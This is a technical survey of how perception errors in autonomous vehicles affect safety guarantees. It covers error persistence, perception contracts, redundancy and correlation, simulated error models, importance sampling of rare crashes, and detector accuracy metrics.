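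In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, the braking car crashes after three false reports of "far" in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.05³ = 0.000125. If runs of such errors last ten frames on average, the confusion matrix is the same, but the probability is 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405, 324 times as high.

If errors persist, assuming they are independent underestimates the risk of a failure that takes several errors in a row, but overestimates the risk when one error is enough. For example, a single false report of "near" makes the car brake early. With a 2% error rate at each of five frames, it does so in 9.6% of approaches if the errors are independent, but in only 2% if the network gets either all five frames wrong or none.

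*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* assumes that its test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and calls relaxing this assumption challenging but important. The assumption also affects the study's filter, which takes another image whenever one fails a check. Each image fails with probability 17.9%, so the model's probability of three failures in a row is 0.6%. But if a shadow on the taxiway caused the first failure, the next two images will probably fail as well, and the aircraft will abort more often than the model predicts.

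Interval Markov decision processes do not solve the problem of persistent errors. An interval of 2% to 11% for the miss probability covers uncertainty about the average rate, but after one miss the probability of another may be 90%.

One remedy is to include the previous report in the state. The matrix then has separate rows for "near, previously reported near" and "near, previously reported far", each with fewer test frames. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* accounts for some persistence by keeping the light constant for 20 steps, but it draws each error within those steps independently. Peper and colleagues treat the environment as a hidden random quantity and sample complete runs, which preserves the dependence between errors in the data. A table of error rates by state does not record that dependence, even if it is calculated from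 these runs.

### What contracts avoid, and the cost

A perception contract needs no assumption about how one error affects the next, because the safety proof covers every sequence of errors the contract allows. Dependence between errors is a problem only for the evidence that the network conforms to the contract, and calibrating on whole drives reduces it.

A contract requires a larger margin. Suppose the braking car's network normally overestimates the distance by at most 1 m, but by up to 10 m in 5% of frames. A contract has to allow the 10 m error in every frame, which requires a threshold of 37 m. With a threshold of 32 m, there are three frames in which a normal estimate would make the car brake in time. The car then crashes in at most 0.0125% of approaches if the large errors are independent, but the figure could be 4% if they come in runs of ten frames. With the 37 m threshold, the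 car is safe in either case.

Complete misses are harder to allow for. If the network could miss the obstacle in every frame, no threshold would be safe, so the contract has to limit the number of consecutive misses. Suppose it allows up to nine in a row and the estimates are otherwise exact. The car then needs ten frames in which it could brake, to guarantee that it detects the obstacle in at least one, and the threshold rises from 27 m to 25 + 10 × 2 = 45 m.

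### Bounding the risk without knowing the dependence

Engineers can also calculate limits on the crash probability from single-frame error rates. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car much like the braking car.

With a threshold of 31 m, the braking car takes three frames between 31 m and 25 m, the last point at which it can still stop. It crashes only if the estimate is above 31 m in all three. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of this error in each frame. Then, however the errors depend on each other,

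crash probability ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

because a crash requires an error even in the most reliable frame. If the errors are independent,

crash probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect an overestimate in one frame to make an overestimate in the next more likely, which would make the true probability higher than this product. They therefore use the first formula to show that a car is safe and the second to show that it is unsafe. (Their version of the second adds one frame, in case the car gets an extra chance to brake.)

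If each error has a probability of 0.001, the crash probability per obstacle is between one in a billion and one in a thousand. If each has a probability of 0.3, the crash probability is at least 2.7%, even if the errors are independent. With one obstacle every 100 km, that would mean a crash about every 3,700 km, so engineers could reject the network without knowing whether its errors persist.

The upper limit is also practical to test. In the paper's example, the target of less than one collision per 100,000 km is met if there is less than one obstacle per 100 km and the error probability in one chosen frame is below 0.001. For a stricter target of one collision per million km, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 test frames and 26,500 km of road data would give 90% confidence, if the true error and obstacle rates are half the permitted ones. Engineers can take each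 test frame from a different obstacle, which makes it much more realistic to treat the samples as independent.

Extra frames do not lower this limit unless one is more reliable than the rest. A faster camera or an earlier braking threshold may make the car much safer, but engineers cannot claim that improvement without evidence about how the errors depend on each other. The example also leaves out tracking and treats unnecessary braking as harmless.

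Salay and colleagues do include a tracker, but they assume independent errors in their calculation. They analysed a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and detects it with PointPillars, a network for laser-sensor data. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and in simulation another five frames without braking can cause a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames.

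PointPillars missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of test frames from uncrowded scenes and 4.5% from crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for the limited number of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses at these higher rates is about 0.001% in uncrowded scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones, or 0.01% overall.

They acknowledge that independence cannot be assumed for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one stopped car in a thousand, those cars would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability, ten times the calculated total. The measured miss rate would also rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a test of about 1,500 frames.

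## Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees compared

Some of the proofs so far cover every error that a contract allows, while others only limit how often the vehicle fails. Written out in full, the guarantees take three forms:

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | For every starting state, and for every sequence of estimates that stay within M(x), the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state. |
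| Probabilistic | A random drive is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. |
| Nested | With a probability of at least 1 − α, the engineers have collected data for which the following is true: a random drive is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. |

Unlike the worst-case guarantee, which contains no probabilities, the probabilistic guarantee depends on how a random drive is defined, including its roads, weather and traffic. Engineers who estimate error rates from data usually get a nested guarantee, in which the probability bound itself holds only with some confidence, because their data may be unrepresentative by chance.

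The two probabilities in the nested form have different consequences. Suppose a manufacturer validates 10,000 cars with a single data set, and α is 5% and β is 1%. If the data are representative, at most 1% of drives are unsafe. There is up to a 5% chance that the data are not representative, in which case all 10,000 cars share the problem and the guarantee sets no limit on the share of unsafe drives.

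### One picture in a million

Suppose that for one image in a million, the braking car's network outputs an obstacle distance of 500 m, whatever the true distance. At ten frames a second, the car takes a million images in about 28 hours of driving.

If some pictures can produce a distance estimate of 500 m whatever the true distance, a contract that covers all real estimates has to allow 500 m in every state. A worst-case proof would then have to cover a car that gets such a picture in every frame and never brakes. No braking threshold prevents a crash in that case, so the proof fails, even though the car may be very safe in practice.

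A probabilistic analysis gives a more useful answer. If the other estimates are exact and the threshold is 27 m, whether the car brakes in time depends on a single frame, so it crashes in about one approach in a million. But engineers are unlikely to discover the image that causes the crash, because a test set of 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing it.

An attacker who discovered it could put it on a poster beside the road, where every passing car would photograph it. The one-in-a-million figure would still be correct for ordinary roads, but not for this one.

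Supporters of worst-case proofs can reply that the contract could exclude the picture or limit how many consecutive frames contain it. The proof then works again, but someone still has to show that the real network satisfies this restriction, which again raises the question of how often the picture occurs.

Supporters of probabilistic guarantees can reply that brakes and tyres also fail occasionally, and that people accept cars with a small enough risk. They can treat a poster that fools the camera as a security problem to be analysed separately. Their reply is weaker for cameras than for brakes, because anyone can place an object in front of a camera.

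### Testing for very rare failures

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p × n)

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 99.99% confidence, the factor is 9.2 instead of 3. Successive frames are not independent trials, so engineers have to count drives or well-separated frames.

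*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) suggests a target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers. Demonstrating this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of driving without a fatal accident, or more than eight years for a million test cars that each drive an hour a day. The paper adds that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

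Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated what such a test would require for perception alone, based on German road deaths in 2019. Their most favourable case assumes one labelled frame every 10 m, a car ten times as safe as a human driver, and 95% confidence. It still requires 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them by hand would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP that year. Automatic labelling would be much cheaper, but engineers would also have to show that the labels are correct.

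### Three sensors and a majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose reducing the data needed by using three separate subsystems based on different technologies, such as camera, radar and lidar (a laser sensor). Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

They assume that errors are nearly independent, in the sense that for any two subsystems

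P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

where c is a moderate constant, and c = 1 covers full independence. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, each of the three pairs fails together with probability at most c × p². The majority therefore misses a danger with probability at most 3 × c × p². The same calculation applies to false alarms, so the total is at most 6 × c × p².

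With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p can be as high as about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for each subsystem, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. By the rule above, showing this takes about 230,000 failure-free hours instead of three billion. Even with c = 10, about 735,000 hours would be enough.

The saving disappears quickly if the errors are correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues show that two subsystems with the same small error probability p and a correlation of ρ between their errors both fail with a probability of about

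ρ × p + p²

For rare errors, ρ is roughly the probability that the second subsystem fails when the first one does. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term far larger than the second. In the majority vote above, each subsystem would need about 180 million failure-free hours.

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a calculation for three identical sensors with a majority vote and a target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour for the whole system.

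| Correlation between errors | Failure-free test hours for a sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 19,200,000 |

The 40-hour figure is so low partly because, in this model, two errors coincide only if they occur in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle. Errors lasting several seconds would overlap much more often.

### Are the sensors' errors independent?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their assumption on physics. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can cause errors in it that they rarely cause in a camera. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but argue that in these conditions the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. Since the vote counts misses and false alarms separately, these errors would not count toward the same total. They also expect the lidar's false alarms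 to make the car drive slowly.

This argument is plausible for typical errors, but the target concerns extremely rare ones. Fog can weaken a lidar's returning light so much that the lidar misses the same obstacle as the camera. Berk and colleagues name objects that reflect little light and strong gusts of rain as possible shared causes of failure. If such a cause makes two sensors fail together once in ten million hours, the system misses the target of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 100, however good the sensors are otherwise.

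Networks can also make the same mistakes because they learned the same task. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images and measured the correlation between their errors. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when the networks shared training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and still 0.58 when all three differed. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65. Of the three changes, using separate training data lowered the correlation most.

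Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks to make different errors. On the letters, this reduced the correlation between the networks' errors to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 even without special training. They estimate that the lowest correlations they found would reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of ten.

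These were toy tasks in which the networks often failed, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. Sensors that measure different physical quantities may well have errors that are much less correlated. But the calculation requires a correlation close to zero, and evidence for that is missing. Berk et al. (2018) list the dependence between the errors of different sensor technologies among the questions not yet fully solved. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce testing, names shared failure modes as a main threat to the validity of this approach.

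Gottschalk and colleagues prove that showing the correlation between two subsystems is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the subsystems are completely uncorrelated. The proposal therefore saves data only if engineers can justify independence in some other way, for example from the physics of the sensors.

The subsystems must also remain separate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed their proposal at Mobileye, whose *AV safety demands true redundancy* contrasts redundancy with the common practice of merging all sensor data into one model of the surroundings. If a single network processes all the data, engineers can't test each sensor separately and multiply the error rates.

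### Validation in a new environment

All these probabilities apply to the environment that produced the data. Peper and colleagues' method for checking whether an error model still applies in new conditions uses the nested form of guarantee twice.

The first guarantee applies to the original environment. If the intervals for the error probabilities contain the true values with confidence 1 − α, the derived lower bound of 1 − β on the probability of success holds with the same confidence.

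The analysis of a new environment starts with the belief that all error probabilities are equally plausible, updates that belief with new data, and calculates how much of the updated belief lies within the old intervals. Suppose the old interval for the braking car's probability of reporting a near obstacle as far is 2% to 11%. If the network makes this error in 4 of 100 images from a new city, the probability that the true rate lies in the interval is about 94%. With 20 errors in 100 images, it is 0.3%.

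This second probability, 1 − γ, is a degree of belief and depends partly on the starting assumption. A smaller α widens the intervals, which makes them more likely to also cover the new environment. But wider intervals allow less favourable probabilities, so the guaranteed success rate falls.

In the first case study, the simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 5%, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% for the most distant starting point to 84% for the nearest. In simulations without a shift in the errors, the agent always succeeded, so the bound was quite conservative.

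The bound also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% for tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% for 0.75 units and 99.98% for 0.5 units, although the main experiment also used 0.5-unit tiles. A low bound may therefore come from a coarse model rather than poor perception.

The second case study used the mountain car, this time with noisy images instead of blurred ones. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. From two starting states, the car was guaranteed to reach the top of the hill with a probability of at least 99.91%. But in both states it was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed, so the result does not cover the difficult part of the task, gaining enough speed in the valley. The new data for this study had the same amount of image noise as the original data, so only the waypoint study tested a changed environment.

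The reported confidence, a median over all tiles, is too high for a guarantee about the whole system. Even the lowest confidence of any tile would be too high, because the theorem requires the probabilities in all tiles to lie within their intervals at once. If each of 576 independent tiles had a confidence of 99.9%, the joint confidence would be only 56%. The first step has a similar gap, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in a tile but not among the tiles.

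### Worst-case proofs inside a probable set

Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee by proving safety for every estimate in M(x) and then measuring how often the network stays within M(x). Since every drive that stays within the contract is safe,

P(drive is safe) ≥ P(all estimates in the drive are within M(x))

Suppose the braking car's contract allows errors of up to 2 m, and the network violates it only on the one picture in a million. An approach with 100 frames has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing that picture, so at least 99.99% of approaches are safe. The true crash rate is closer to one in a million, because the picture is harmless in most frames. To support the 99.99% figure with tests, engineers would need about 30,000 approaches without a violation.

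Combining worst-case and probabilistic guarantees works only if the probability refers to whole drives, as in conformal calibration on complete runs, and if the test drives resemble those in operation. Engineers also have to finalize the contract before they look at the test data.

A worst-case proof does not reduce the amount of data needed to show that failures are very rare. If the only evidence for a crash rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is that the network stays within its contract, violations must also be that rare, and showing this takes three billion hours of data. The worst-case approach does let engineers change the controller and repeat only the proof, as long as the perception tests also cover the states that the new controller visits.

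Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that their planning rules never cause an accident if the car perceives its surroundings correctly, and they validate perception statistically on recorded drives. They argue that one set of recordings is enough because any reasonable driving policy has only a minor effect on what the sensors encounter. That may be true in ordinary traffic, but engineers have to check it, because in the earlier example a new braking threshold invalidated a conformal bound.

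The combined guarantee also gives some protection against attackers. Someone who can shift the braking car's estimates by at most 2 m cannot cause a crash, whatever sequence of shifts they choose. The roadside poster causes a much larger error, and the measured probability of such errors does not apply to attacks, because nobody was attacking the car during the tests.

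## Perception error models in driving simulation

Driving simulators also use perception error models, but for testing rather than proof. A simulator stores the true position of every object. In each frame, the error model shifts some objects at random, deletes others, and passes the altered list to the driving software, which treats it as the output of real sensors. If an obstacle is 30 m from the braking car, the model might place it at 29.2 m in one frame and 30.7 m in the next, then leave it out of the third.

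A perception contract has to contain every estimate that the network can produce, whereas a sampled error model only has to produce errors about as often as the network does. Simulation runs cover only the error sequences that were sampled, and the real network may produce a different one, so no number of safe runs can prove safety. Requiring safety for every error the model could draw would not work either, because many models use a Gaussian distribution, which gives even a 50 m error some tiny probability, and no controller would pass. The stability proof by Yan and colleagues also uses a probabilistic error model, but it works with the probabilities directly instead of sampling from them.

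In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) used simulation to build a perception model that is closer to a contract. The model gives a set of possible estimates for each state. The researchers use a search tool to find simulated drives in which the controller fails, and fit the sets to include the estimates from those drives. They then design a new controller and repeat the process until the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts. The sets reflect only the failures the search found, and Ghosh and colleagues do not claim that the sets cover all possible errors.

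The alternative to an error model is to render camera images and run the real network on them. This takes much more computing power, and the network may make different errors on rendered images. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), purely simulated camera images had a structural similarity of 0.21 to real ones (identical images score 1). In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary as long as the simulated perception system fails in the same situations as the real one.

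### True objects in, perturbed objects out

The model in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* turns the list of true objects into the list that the driving software receives. It has three parts:

- a statistical description of the errors and how they develop over time
- a division of the car's surroundings into zones, because some areas are within range of several sensors and others of only one
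- environmental conditions such as light and fog, each of which can have its own error statistics

The study connected the model to the driving simulator LGSVL and to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and bypassed Apollo's perception software. The experiments used only the first part of the model, with hand-picked settings.

In one scenario, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light, while the other vehicle disappeared at random from the object list. A two-state Markov chain controlled the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection separately. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short. The 75% figure is specific to Apollo's planner in this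 scenario.

Random errors in a pedestrian's position made little difference to safety. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so its planning was at fault. It was dangerous, however, when the model detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the probability of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much like the Uber car in Tempe. Frequent short interruptions did little harm when the obstacle was already in the car's path, but they were dangerous when the car had to predict that the obstacle would enter its path.

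### Fitting a model to recorded drives

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-picked settings with values fitted to data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 recorded scenes in nuScenes and matched its detections to the true objects. They grouped the objects by how much of each was visible and by position around the car, in rings 10 m wide and sectors of 30 degrees. Each group has two parameters for how detections start and stop, and five for the errors in distance and direction. Where a group had little data, a smoothing method moved its values towards those of neighbouring groups.

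They fitted one model for a camera alone, one for lidar alone and one for all sensors together, and simulated each 500 times in three scenarios. The table shows how often the car came within 1 m of an obstacle.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The car follows another vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

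The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the danger. The earlier study's finding that position errors matter little therefore seems to hold only for the errors in that study.

The fitted model may also exaggerate the camera's weakness because it draws a new position error in every frame, which makes a pedestrian appear to jump back and forth. A real camera's distance errors are probably similar from one frame to the next, which would make the pedestrian's movement easier to follow.

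According to Piazzoni and colleagues, an error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with real perception. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. They suggest a simpler but weaker check that compares the size and distribution of the simulated errors with those of the real ones.

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an industrial study, suggests that this weaker check can be misleading. The researchers used recorded drives from Uber's self-driving cars, with lidar data and labelled true positions. They ran a real perception and prediction system on the lidar data and compared several error models that had to reproduce its output without sensor data. They trained the system and the error models on separate drives, so the error models learned from errors the system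 made on drives it had not been trained on.

They then gave a motion planner the real and simulated outputs for the same scenes and compared the planned paths over the next three seconds. In the table, a "real" collision occurs when the planner uses the real output. The last column follows from the two collision scores in the paper.

| Error model | Match with real vehicle detections | Difference in planned position after 3 s | Real collisions found, per 100 | False collisions, per 100 real ones |
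|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception | 56.9% | 9.5 cm | 58 | 10 |
| Simple Gaussian noise | 0.4% | 15.9 cm | 93 | 169 |
| Noise fitted to the overall error distribution | 12.1% | 18.0 cm | 94 | 271 |
| Errors predicted separately for each object | 70.4% | 7.0 cm | 64 | 10 |
| Neural network that uses the whole scene | 82.3% | 5.6 cm | 74 | 14 |

(The match is an average precision, which measures how well two sets of detected boxes agree.)

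Simulations that assume perfect perception miss 42 of every 100 real collisions. Simulations with random noise reproduce almost all of them but add far more false ones. The third model has the right overall distribution of errors and the right rate of missed objects, yet it produces the most false collisions, probably because it assigns errors to the wrong objects. For example, it deletes a vehicle in plain view as often as one that is mostly hidden. The groups in Piazzoni and colleagues' model partly avoid this problem.

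Even the best model misses a quarter of the real collisions. The comparison also covers only one plan at a time, because recorded lidar data exist only for the route the car took. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model remains accurate once an error has led the car off that route.

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) used a network to imitate lidar detectors running in the simulator CARLA, which let them test whole drives. The network takes facts such as an object's position, speed, size and visibility, and returns a probability of detection and a distribution for the reported position. With the network, cars drove much as they did with the real detectors, and the computing time fell to a twentieth. However, the detectors were processing simulated lidar data, so the agreement provides little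 evidence about errors on real roads.

### Sampling rare crashes

Simulation with realistic error rates rarely produces a crash if the crash requires many errors in a row. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and must miss an obstacle in 20 consecutive frames to cause a crash. If the errors are independent, we would expect one crash in 10⁴⁰ runs.

Importance sampling makes errors more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the braking car crashes after three misses in a row, each with a probability of 5%, which happens in one approach in 8,000. If the simulator raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each of these crashes is (0.05 / 0.5)³ = 1/1,000 as likely under the original error rates, so it counts as only a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is then 1/8 × 1/1,000 = 1/8,000, which is correct. In general,

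crash probability ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(run) / q(run) over all crashes

where N is the number of runs, p is a run's probability under the error model and q is its probability under the altered error rates.

It is hard to choose error rates that cause crashes without making the runs extremely unlikely. Innes and Ramamoorthy do this with a network that learns a suitable detection rate for each distance. The network is first trained to imitate the error model. After each batch of 100 simulations, they select the least safe runs and train the network to make such runs more common, giving more weight to those that are more likely under the error model. They do this ten times, then run a final 100 simulations for the estimate.

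The method was tested on a car following another at 70 km/h when the car in front suddenly brakes. The error model imitated the YOLOv3 detector on real traffic photographs from the KITTI data set.

| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original error rates | 0 of 10,000 runs | 0 |
| 50% detection rate at all distances | 77 of 100 runs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% detection rate at all distances | 748 of 1,000 runs | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
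| Learned detection rates | 52 of 100 runs | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At a crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, plain sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash. The flat 50% detection rate produced the most crashes but gave a far lower estimate, because its runs contain many harmless misses at safe distances and each miss makes the run less likely. The learned detection rates stay between 98% and 99.9% at safe distances and fall only where the car needs to brake. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is still rough, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

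The estimate also applies to the error model, which may differ greatly from the real detector. The calculation multiplies the miss probabilities of individual frames, so it underestimates the risk if misses persist from frame to frame. The error model takes in the other car's type, position, orientation and visibility, but not the weather or the reflections on the road. Given one detected and one missed object, it rates the detected one as more detectable only 78% of the time, so its inputs must omit much of what causes misses. Some of those causes will last for the whole approach. If YOLOv3 missed one car in a million for the whole approach, the crash probability would be about one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate.

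### Lidar models for traffic simulators

Traffic simulators such as SUMO can handle large road networks because they represent vehicles as moving boxes, without sensor data. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, developed an error model for these simulators called MIDAR. It predicts whether the lidar detector CenterPoint would detect a vehicle from the vehicle's size, its distance and the other vehicles blocking the view. On the measure for which Innes and Ramamoorthy's model scored 78%, MIDAR scored 94% on simulated lidar data and 86% on real data from nuScenes. It needed less than 0.5 GB of graphics memory, compared with 21 GB for simulating the lidar and running the detector. With 15% of vehicles automated, each simulation step was 2.6 times as fast.

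Zhu and Feng used MIDAR to test an adaptive traffic light that relies on reports from automated vehicles, which made up 3% of traffic. Average delay was 58 seconds with perfect detection, 64 seconds with random misses and 77 seconds with MIDAR. The random misses matched CenterPoint's miss rate at each distance, so the total number of misses was similar. But in MIDAR, vehicles behind a truck can stay hidden for a long time, and the traffic light then gives them too little green time.

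They did not run this test with the real detector, CenterPoint, but they did use CenterPoint in a second application, which reconstructs the paths of all vehicles from partial observations. Assuming perfect detection underestimated the average position error obtained with CenterPoint by 14%, and assuming random misses underestimated it by 10%. With MIDAR, the error was within 0.2% of the CenterPoint result.

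### Injecting false perceptions

Engineers can also inject errors without trying to match their real frequency, to find out which ones the driving software tolerates. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that has to cross a one-way street between five other vehicles. They ran 9,661 simulations with injected errors and 8,695 without, and about 1% of those without ended in a collision.

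| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 |
| All positions are rotated by a fixed angle | 2.5 |
| A vehicle is invented | 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, and intermittent errors multiplied them by 2.3. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The ranking depends on the layout of the crossing. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotations to the left had no significant effect.

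Nascimento and colleagues also found that the average minimum distance to other vehicles fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m, which they interpret as a hidden risk. The injected errors cannot explain all of this drop. In half of the injection runs, a single random draw decided whether the error occurred, so only about 18% of those runs contained one. Yet the average distance in that half fell by 1.73 m. To cause this on their own, the errors would have had to reduce the distance by 9.5 m in the affected runs, which is more than the original 8.6 m. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed. The collision results are more convincing, because the odds of a collision did not rise at error probabilities of 1% or 5% but were 8.5 times as high at 50%.

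### The missing false alarms

Many fitted models cannot generate detections of nonexistent objects, because they start from the list of true objects and only move or delete them. These include MIDAR and the models of Piazzoni and colleagues, Sadeghi and colleagues, and Innes and Ramamoorthy. The whole-scene network of Wong and colleagues is an exception because it can place a detection anywhere.

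Zhu and Feng justify the omission by noting that false detections are rarer than misses. In their nuScenes data, however, CenterPoint made 2.65 false detections per frame and missed 3.30 vehicles, so MIDAR leaves out 45% of the detection errors. (Some of these may be real vehicles reported in the wrong place, which count as both a miss and a false detection.)

If a perception error model omits false detections, the simulated car never brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, so the simulation cannot show how often such braking would cause rear-end collisions. Engineers who use the simulator to tune the driving software may also conclude that the car should brake fully at the first detection, which on the road would make it stop repeatedly for no reason. If the model includes false detections but generates them independently in each frame, waiting for several frames looks like a reliable way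 to filter them out, although on the road a false detection may last as long as the wait.

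## Accuracy scores and safety-relevant measures

Researchers usually compare object detectors by scores that count errors, whatever their consequences. Most of these scores build on two ratios:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from above, a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide covers 9 m². If the detector places its box 0.5 m too far away along the car's length, the boxes share 8 m² and together cover 10 m², so the IoU is 0.8. A common threshold for cars is 0.7, so this detection would count as correct.

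The detector also gives each detection a confidence. If engineers accept less confident detections, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test contains four real cars and the detector reports five:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
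| 0.70 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each car found adds a quarter of the precision at that point, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all classes, such as cars and pedestrians.

### Equal recall, unequal danger

Suppose a test set has 100 obstacles, with 30 closer than 30 m and 30 beyond 60 m. Detector A misses everything beyond 60 m and detector B misses everything within 30 m. Each detects all the other obstacles, so both have a recall of 70%.

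Detector A first detects the obstacle at 60 m, and the car brakes at 27 m as usual. Detector B detects the obstacle from 100 m down to 30 m, then loses it before the estimated distance reaches the braking threshold. Unless a tracker retains the obstacle, the car hits it at 20 m/s. Detector A would remain safe even if it missed everything beyond 30 m, which would cut its recall to 30%.

Real detectors rarely differ as neatly as those in the example, and standard scores predict collisions better than it suggests. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car in CARLA. The correlation between average precision and the number of collisions had a magnitude of 0.90, which rose to 0.96 when nearby objects were given more weight. But the 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested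 after 36 and 72 hours of training, so the better ones were probably better at most distances. The result is therefore weaker evidence that these scores can guide a choice between two good detectors with different weaknesses.

### Measuring the change in the plan

One alternative is to run a planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next few seconds. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the following over future times:

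sum of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) over all positions x

P is the planner's distribution given the true objects, and Q is its distribution given the detected ones. The score is zero if the two are identical.

In a simplified case, the planner chooses only between braking and driving on. If it brakes with probability 90% when its input includes an obstacle and 10% when the detector misses that obstacle, the divergence is 1.76. If missing a distant parked car lowers the probability of braking from 10% to 9%, the divergence is only 0.0006.

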